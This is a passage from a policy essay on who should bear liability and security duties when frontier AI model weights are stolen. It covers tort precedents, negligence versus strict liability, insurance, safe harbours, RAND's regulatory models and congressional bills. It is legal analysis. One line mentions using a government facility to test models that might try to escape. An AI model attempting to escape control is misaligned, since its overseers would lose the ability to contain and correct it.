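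The closest precedent concerns Robert Stevens, who died in 2001 after inhaling anthrax that someone had sent to his workplace in Florida. His widow sued the US government and the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, for failing to secure the anthrax. The defendants argued that they were not liable for a third party's wrongdoing when they had no special relationship with Stevens, according to WFSU's *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008). The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked Florida's Supreme Court whether a laboratory that handles such dangerous material must take reasonable care to protect the public from its theft. Justice Anstead (2008) wrote for the court in *United States of America, Et Al. v. Maureen Stevens, Etc* that it must. The government later settled for $2.5 million without admitting fault, so the case never established whether the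 laboratory had been careless.

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003) dealt with a much larger crime. The airlines accepted that they owed a duty of care to their passengers, but not to people on the ground. They said they could not have foreseen the attacks, because terrorists had never before used a hijacked airliner to destroy a building. Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the claims. He held that the airlines did not need to foresee the exact method, because a hijacked plane might obviously crash and kill people below. They controlled who and what came on board, and the same screening protected passengers and people on the ground. The number of victims did not matter either, as long as the claims came from people who had suffered injury or property damage. He also let claims against Boeing and the operators of the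 World Trade Center proceed.

Hellerstein distinguished two earlier cases in which courts rejected claims against the makers of fertiliser that terrorists turned into bombs. Fertiliser is a useful product, and its makers had no control over who bought it. A developer that keeps its weights private is more like the airline, since it decides who can access them. If a rival distils the model through ordinary accounts, the developer looks more like the fertiliser maker, though it can check its customers more easily.

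The ruling is a limited precedent because Hellerstein expressly left open whether the airlines had been negligent and whether the hijackers' crime broke the chain of causation. The claims came to more than $30 billion and the litigation lasted until December 2017, according to *The September 11, 2001 Terrorist Attack and Litigation Aftermath*, but no trial ever settled the question of negligence.

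In 2012 Hellerstein also threw out a claim against United Airlines over 7 World Trade Center, which collapsed after burning debris from an American Airlines crash hit the building complex. JURIST's *Federal judge grants summary judgment against 9/11 negligence claim* (2012) reports that the claimants argued United shared responsibility for a checkpoint in Portland that two of the hijackers had passed through. According to Steptoe's *Judge Hellerstein Rules United Not Liable for World Trade Center Tower 7*, he found that United owed them no duty and cited the danger of limitless liability. A supplier whose weak network let a spy reach another company's weights might escape liability for the same reason.

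### Negligence, strict liability and a cap

Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing and the victims bear the remaining loss. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes strict liability instead. He compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where the person responsible pays for any injury, however careful they were. In a talk at Harvard in February 2026, he combined strict liability with compulsory insurance, with the required coverage increasing with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

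Weil argues that courts in negligence cases examine particular precautions and seldom ask whether the defendant should have engaged in the activity at all. If no precaution can reliably stop the strongest states from stealing the weights, strict liability, unlike negligence, makes a developer consider the remaining risk when it decides whether to train a model.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence can cover such decisions too. He also doubts that AI development will count as "abnormally dangerous", because the *Restatement* excludes activities in common use and dangerous capabilities are spreading. His main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, but they receive only part of the benefit, so they might withhold useful features. This is persuasive for a chatbot that answers medical questions but less so for theft, because refusing to answer a doctor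 does nothing to secure the weights. Strict liability would still make it more expensive to train and keep any powerful model.

The opening example shows how the rules differ if the firm can pay and every victim can prove a claim. The firm's costs include the price of the measure and its own expected losses. The last column assumes the firm chooses the cheaper option.

| Rule | Firm's yearly cost without the measure | With the measure | Yearly expected loss left with others |
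|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $100m | $320m | $2.5bn |
| Negligence | $2.6bn | $320m | $500m |
| Strict liability | $2.6bn | $820m | $0 |
| Strict liability up to $10bn | $600m | $420m | $400m |

All three liability rules lead the firm to install the measure, but they differ in who pays for the harm from thefts that still happen. A cap on liability makes the risk easier to insure, but if the cap were below $5.5 billion, the firm would be better off without the measure.

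*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) recommended holding developers liable for catastrophes regardless of who causes the damage, as nuclear operators are, and requiring those that release their weights to carry insurance. Extending this to stolen weights would be simple in principle, but a shared pool like the one under the Price-Anderson Act would work differently with so few members. If five developers split a $10 billion bill equally, one whose carelessness allowed the theft would pay only $2 billion, too little to justify the cost of preventing it. The pool would have to inspect its members or charge careless ones more.

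Compulsory insurance also needs willing insurers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. War exclusions might remove cover for thefts by states as well. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) points out that insurance cannot replace liability, because a company that owes victims nothing has little reason to insure against their losses.

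### What the hospital would have to prove

The hospital would first have to show that its attackers used the stolen copy. A developer keeps records of what its customers ask, but a thief runs the model on his own computers and can delete any records. The attackers might instead have used a model that anyone can download.

In a negligence case the hospital would then have to show that better security would probably have stopped the theft. A measure that cuts the chance of theft from 5% to 1% would prevent four-fifths of thefts, so the hospital should succeed. But if the thief is a state and the measure only cuts the chance from 5% to 3%, it would prevent two-fifths of thefts. That is less than "more likely than not", so the claim could fail, even though the measure would save other people an expected $1 billion a year for $300 million. A developer could therefore neglect a worthwhile defence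 against states without having to pay for the resulting harm.

Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Guido Calabresi, by then a judge, held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. That inference would help the hospital link poor security to the theft, but it would not help much in showing which model the attackers used.

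### Losses no company can pay

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds its assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe of $200 billion. A $10 million safety programme would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, and a $50 million one would cut it to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the better programme costs $40 million more but reduces the developer's own expected loss by only $25 million, so the developer chooses the cheaper one, even though the better one would reduce society's expected loss by a further $1 billion.

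A negligence rule can work better here. If a court would accept the $50 million programme as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it owes nothing after a catastrophe, while the cheaper programme would cost it $60 million, including expected liability. This works only if developers can predict what courts will accept. Under Weil's proposal, courts would instead charge developers punitive damages for large risks when smaller harms come to court, but a stolen model might cause no smaller harm before a catastrophe.

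Governments may also step in after a disaster. Within weeks of the September 11 attacks, Congress capped the airlines' liability at their insurance cover and created a public fund for victims. Claimants did not have to prove fault, but they could receive at most $250,000 for non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. The fund was quicker and more certain for victims than a lawsuit, and taxpayers paid for it. A developer that expects similar help has less reason to spend on security.

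### Victims abroad

Foreign victims of a stolen model would face a further obstacle, because American courts can send a case to another country if that seems a more suitable place for it. They sent the claims of victims of the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal to India, where the company settled for $470 million, about a seventh of what the Indian government had sought. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* notes that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, so Europeans cannot count on a special AI law either. If foreign victims rarely recover anything, developers will tend to ignore harm to them when deciding how much to spend on security.

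### Safe harbours and the incentive to hide a theft

Liability gives a developer a reason to keep quiet about a theft. If nobody knows the weights were stolen, a hospital harmed with them won't know to sue the developer. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits can also discourage companies from investigating, because whatever they find may become evidence against them.

One remedy, which Ramakrishnan suggests legislatures consider, is extra damages for developers that fail to disclose harmful incidents or to hire independent investigators. The damages would have to be large, because a company that expects to be found out one time in ten will stay silent unless the penalty is more than ten times what it saves by doing so.

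Another option is to reward openness with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets certain conditions. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) uses "carrot" for immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure, and "net" for compensation that does not depend on fault. Some American states already use safe harbours for ordinary data breaches. Since 2018 Ohio has given companies a defence against some negligence claims if their security follows a recognised standard. Connecticut's version, from 2021, protects them only from punitive damages.

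For model weights, a safe harbour could require a developer to pass an outside test at a stated security level and to report any theft within days. The developer would then know in advance what it had to do, instead of guessing how jurors might judge it after a disaster. But the safe harbour would work only if the test were reliable. One based on self-assessment would have protected MORSECORP, the defence contractor with the inflated security score. The standard would also have to rise as models become more dangerous and attackers improve.

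Full immunity would leave the hospital with nothing, which is hard to justify when the developer is much better able to insure. A partial safe harbour seems fairer. In the opening example, a developer that met the standard and reported on time could owe at most $10 billion, while one that hid the theft would face unlimited liability. The cap would still be high enough to make the security measure worth buying. Prompt reporting may also help the hospital more than the right to sue, because a warning could give it time to repair its systems before an attack. Lawsuits can be slow, and the September 11 claimants who went to court waited up to 16 years for their cases to end.

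## Proposals for dividing the work between AI companies and government

Lawsuits settle who pays after a theft, but most proposals for reform concern what a developer must do beforehand, who makes sure it does so, and which jobs the government should take on. They range from voluntary cooperation to state control of frontier development.

### How security rules break down

The most detailed comparison is a RAND study by Mitch and colleagues, which looked for lessons in the American security rules for other industries. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Relatively few interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and some officials were reluctant to talk while a new administration was taking over. More seriously, there is little public data on how secure the regulated firms are, so the team could not say which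 rules protect best, and the study is better evidence of how such rules fail.

The law behind the federal security rules for chemical plants expired in 2023, so the cybersecurity agency CISA can no longer enforce the rules. Before that, officials had gone more than ten years without updating their cybersecurity guidance, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them.

The US health department enforces security rules for more than a million healthcare providers, insurers and related firms. Between 2010 and 2023 its investigative staff shrank by 30%, at one point to 60 people, while breaches and complaints rose. In the electricity industry, NERC could for years only ask power companies to follow its standards, and some did not fully comply. NERC asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

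Security checks can also make firms look safer than they are. Shops that take card payments have to pass a security scan, but researchers found that some scanning tools missed known flaws, so shops with serious weaknesses still received certificates.

A regulator of frontier AI would have an easier job in one respect, because it would oversee only a handful of companies and could inspect each one often. But it could still lose its staff or legal powers, as the health and chemical regulators did.

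### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues then designed three sets of rules for AI developers and added a fourth, looser option. They give no budget for any of the four, so the payment entries below are based mainly on who would have to install the protection.

| Model | Who sets the standard | Who pays | Who checks | What a failing developer faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Developers | Government inspectors and hackers | Fines, a halt to training or release, public naming |
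| Authorisation for federal use | The office that approves cloud services for federal agencies | Developers that supply the government | Accredited outside assessors, then that office | Loss of permission to supply agencies |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers and security experts | Members | Outside auditors that the consortium accredits | Loss of the certificate, public naming |
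| Voluntary cooperation | Each developer, with federal guidance | Developers, with some free help from taxpayers | Nobody has to | Nothing |

Under the mandatory model, Congress would give regulatory power to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that now tests AI models by agreement with their developers. The office's requirements for each model would depend on how much computing went into training it.

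| Calculations used in training | Security duties | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ | Baseline controls and a plan to stop foreign states | Regular audits, test attacks by the government, continuous reporting |
| 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Baseline controls and a security plan | Yearly audits |
| Less than 10²³ | Baseline controls and registration of the model | The developer's own certificate |

The baseline would roughly match RAND's SL3, and the plan for defending against foreign states would aim for SL3 to SL4. Regulators would prescribe the baseline controls in detail but let developers choose how to stop foreign states. Detailed rules are easy to check but can suit some sites badly. For example, requiring a fence around every site with dangerous chemicals makes little sense for one laboratory on an open university campus.

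Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, since distillation can give a model abilities that would otherwise take far more computing to develop. The bottom tier also has no lower limit, so taken literally, it would require a student who trained a small general-purpose model to guard it against crime syndicates. Legislators would need to add an exemption.

The study's example fines start at $100,000 for faults such as late incident reports and rise to $10 million for repeatedly failing to install core controls. For systemic failures, wilful negligence or a compromised sensitive system, they start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day until the developer fixes the problem. A cap, such as 2% of annual revenue, would limit the total. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the cap would be $1 billion, which the daily fines would take about 200 days to reach.

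These fines would punish slow repairs more than poor security. The regulator would typically begin by listing the faults and setting a deadline, such as 30 days for critical ones, and a developer that met the deadline would pay nothing. Developers could therefore put off an expensive measure until an inspector demanded it. The regulator's other powers might matter more. It would review each large developer's security plan, and it could stop the developer from training new models after repeated or severe violations. That would probably hurt a company racing its rivals more than a fine would.

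The White House could introduce the second model, authorisation for federal use, by changing federal purchasing rules, without a new law. Developers would need protection equivalent to SL1 to SL3 if agencies used their models on personnel records, SL4 for law enforcement data, and SL5 for secret and top secret material. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3, so a strict reading of these requirements would limit both to the lowest tier. Agencies that already depend on their models would be tempted to grant exceptions. A developer could also avoid the rules by giving up federal customers, just as a company can avoid the Pentagon's security rules by giving up defence contracts.

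Industry certification would let people who know the systems well choose the most cost-effective security measures, but it would be hard to enforce. Card companies can penalise a shop that ignores their security rules or stop it from taking cards, but AI developers have no similar power over each other. A consortium could publish the names of members that fell short, though this might discourage others from joining. Cloud providers could come closest to the card companies' power by agreeing not to rent computers to uncertified developers, but some of those providers are AI developers themselves.

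Mitch and colleagues rate the mandatory model highest for security but also most burdensome for industry. They rate voluntary cooperation lowest for security, with almost no burden. They base these ratings on judgement, not measurements. They do not name a best approach, because the choice depends on how dangerous one expects frontier AI models to become.

### Warnings, staff checks and test attacks

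Under any of the four models, developers would need help that no company can buy, such as government intelligence on which foreign services are targeting them and how. One industry expert told the RAND team that officials share too many technical details, which companies can often find themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. Others complained that so many agencies offer information that companies don't know whom to call. The study recommends a single point of contact, and either security clearances for some staff or short declassified summaries. A summary can reach everyone who needs it, while a cleared employee learns more but cannot tell most colleagues.

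AI companies partly make up for their limited access to government intelligence by hiring former intelligence officers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how developers recruit from American intelligence agencies, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA. Former officers know how spies work, but they lose access to current files when they leave. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, says they would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialist government expertise.

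Government hackers could also test a developer's defences using secret knowledge of how foreign services operate. CISA's team once spent eight months attacking a federal agency's network in this way, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three months. Federal teams already do such work free for defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, but they are short of staff, and CISA's team shrank in early 2025. A developer may also hesitate to reveal its weaknesses to a government that could later regulate it. The study suggests starting with joint exercises, in which the company's defenders watch the attack and respond as it happens.

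Staff checks are harder to arrange, because a full security clearance requires American citizenship. The government could instead search its files for an employee's links to foreign intelligence and tell the company only whether the employee passed. Before the chemical-plant rules lapsed, a similar check against a terrorism watchlist found at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access to plants. But watchlists contain mistakes, and an innocent researcher could lose a job without learning why. Such checks might also miss an employee who steals for money. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who took the supercomputer files, seems to have wanted investors for his own company.

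Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND lists for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security guidance. Several important measures had no detailed standard, including limits on how fast a model can send out data and ways to monitor access to its weights. If a law required these measures now, inspectors would have little to check them against.

### A government facility for model weights

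In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed that the government build a secure data centre. Defence and intelligence agencies, CAISI and research centres such as RAND would write guidelines for reaching SL4 or SL5 and test them there. Developers and chip makers could donate the hardware. IFP cites RAND's estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a small trial version and $277 million to $345 million for a full one.

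Agencies could use the building for their own sensitive work and to test models that might try to escape. In an emergency, a developer could move its most dangerous weights there. IFP thinks such a move could matter most if a company trained a model able to do AI research by itself, since a foreign state could use a stolen copy to develop more models.

The proposal would cost little relative to what governments and developers might learn from it. If government engineers with access to secret intelligence could not reach SL5 in a purpose-built facility, it would be unreasonable to fine a company for failing to do so. If they succeeded, developers could copy the design and would find it harder to say that nobody knows how to reach it.

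The facility would be much less useful as protection against theft. RAND's estimates are for a data centre that runs finished models, and training the largest ones takes far more computers. A developer would also still need copies elsewhere to serve customers, and a spy could steal one. Moving the weights would help most with a model the company had decided not to sell.

### Two texts for Congress

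The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. This could close a gap in California's law, which sets no minimum. The under secretary would also receive reports of unauthorised access to model weights.

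Private organisations would do most of the checking. The Commerce Department would license them and require them to be independent of the developers they assess, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill. A June draft required them to verify compliance twice a year and made developers liable for up to $1 million a day for violations, Roll Call reported. The bill as introduced requires audits once a year, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The June draft also protected the auditors from liability, IAPP noted, so an auditor that missed a security flaw might owe nothing to the victims. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

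In October, Politico published a rival draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that developers could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

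The evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The faulty scans in the card industry suggest this worry is realistic. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would weigh the harm an order would do to the developer and its users. Hashim considers the draft much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act but says it has good provisions on company security.

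Both texts would override state laws on frontier AI. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft after criticism from safety advocates. Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a judge involved, because it lost 19 days of sales in June to an order that no court had reviewed. But a court hearing is better suited to a dispute over releasing a model than to an intrusion in progress, when officials may have only hours to act.

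Private auditors, licensed or not, could confirm that a developer installs updates and limits access to its weights. Neither they nor the hackers a developer hires could show that its defenses would stop a foreign intelligence service. A bill that relied on private auditors alone would mainly improve security below SL4.

### Duty, licence or state control

Officials and former officials disagree about how far the government should go. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that developers have a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about models that could serve as weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He also praised OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for agreeing to give the government early access to such models. Michael was talking about the dangers of models such as Anthropic's Mythos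 and did not mention the theft of weights. If his principle were applied to theft, each company would decide what "careful" means, as most already do.

Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, said AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", Mehta reports. The record in other industries supports her view, since power companies and defence contractors both fell short when nobody could make them comply or checked that they had.

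David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has warned that voluntary review can turn into licensing. In June 2026, officials restricted OpenAI's and Anthropic's models soon after setting up the voluntary scheme, which supports his warning. This is a good argument against informal pressure, but also for a written law, because a company that needs the government's approval in practice is better off if it can read the conditions and appeal to a court.

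Others would go beyond licensing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher who complained about OpenAI's security before it dismissed him, predicted in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that the government would be running frontier development by 2027 or 2028, with the leading researchers in a secure facility. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, objected that China would notice such a project and might sabotage it.

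Under state control, the government alone would set the security standard, pay for it and guard the model weights. Officials could vet everyone involved, isolate the computers and slow the work down without worrying about domestic competitors. State control would also remove outside inspection, because the government would be checking itself.

Governments lose secrets too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom British security had cleared, passed bomb designs from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. NotPetya, the malware that cost Merck about $1.4 billion, spread partly through EternalBlue, a hacking tool that leaked in 2017 and that experts widely attribute to the NSA. The agency is not known to have compensated any victims. A hospital harmed by the use of AI model weights stolen from a government project could also go uncompensated.

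### One theft under different rules

In an invented example, a foreign intelligence service enters a developer's network through a software flaw that the developer has not patched, though a fix has been available for three months. The service then uses a second flaw, which nobody else knows about, to get past the controls on the weights and copy the developer's best model, which took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A year later, criminals who obtained the copy shut down a hospital, which loses $200 million.

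The last two rows of the table show two versions of a rule that divides the duty by type of attack. Both versions assume that whoever fails in the duty must compensate the victims.

| Rule | What the developer faces | What the government faces |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | An order to repair the fault within 30 days, and about $160m in fines if it takes 60 | Nothing |
| Authorisation for federal use | Possible loss of its federal customers, if it has any | Nothing |
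| Industry certification | Possible loss of its certificate, if it has one | Nothing |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nothing | Nothing |
| Duty divided by who attacked | Nothing, because the thief was a state | $200m |
| Duty divided by how hard the attack was to stop | A share of the $200m, for the old flaw | A share, for the unknown flaw |

The hospital would receive no money under any of RAND's four models. Fines would go to the government, and the other penalties would only reduce the developer's business. Mandatory standards would still help the hospital indirectly, because a developer's breach of them would support a negligence claim.

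One option is to divide the duty by type of attacker. The developer would have to stop criminals, corporate spies and its own staff, roughly the attackers at SL3, and the state would be responsible for foreign intelligence services. The 1967 rule on enemy attacks draws a similar line for nuclear reactors. In this example, the division would excuse a developer that had ignored a known flaw for three months. Every robbed company would also have a reason to blame a foreign state. The government would usually hold the best evidence about who did it, and would owe $200 million if the attacker was a state. Some hackers fit neither category, such as the two Chinese men whom American prosecutors accused of working sometimes for a ministry and sometimes for themselves.

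The nuclear regulator largely avoided this problem in 2007, when it began to ask whether a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat an attacker, whatever his allegiance. An AI rule could work the same way. The developer would be responsible for any theft that the required security measures should have stopped, even if the thief was a spy, and the state would be responsible for thefts that succeeded despite those measures. Investigators would need to find out how the thief got in, which they can often learn from the company's records, but they would not need to prove who sent him.

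The invented theft required both flaws, so the developer and the government would argue over their shares of the liability. The developer could say that such a capable service would have found another way in. The government could reply that the service might have given up or triggered an alarm. A law could avoid this argument by fixing the shares in advance. If each share were half, for example, the hospital would collect $100 million from the developer and $100 million from the state. But with fixed shares, a developer that had missed one update would pay as much as one that had missed fifty.

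Congress would also have to let victims claim the state's share, either in court or from a public fund. Otherwise the hospital would bear that half itself. Even if Congress did this, taxpayers would pay, and officials who failed to pass on a warning would lose no money of their own. After each theft, an outside body such as the Government Accountability Office could investigate whether an agency had known that the developer was a target and, if so, why it did not warn the developer in time.
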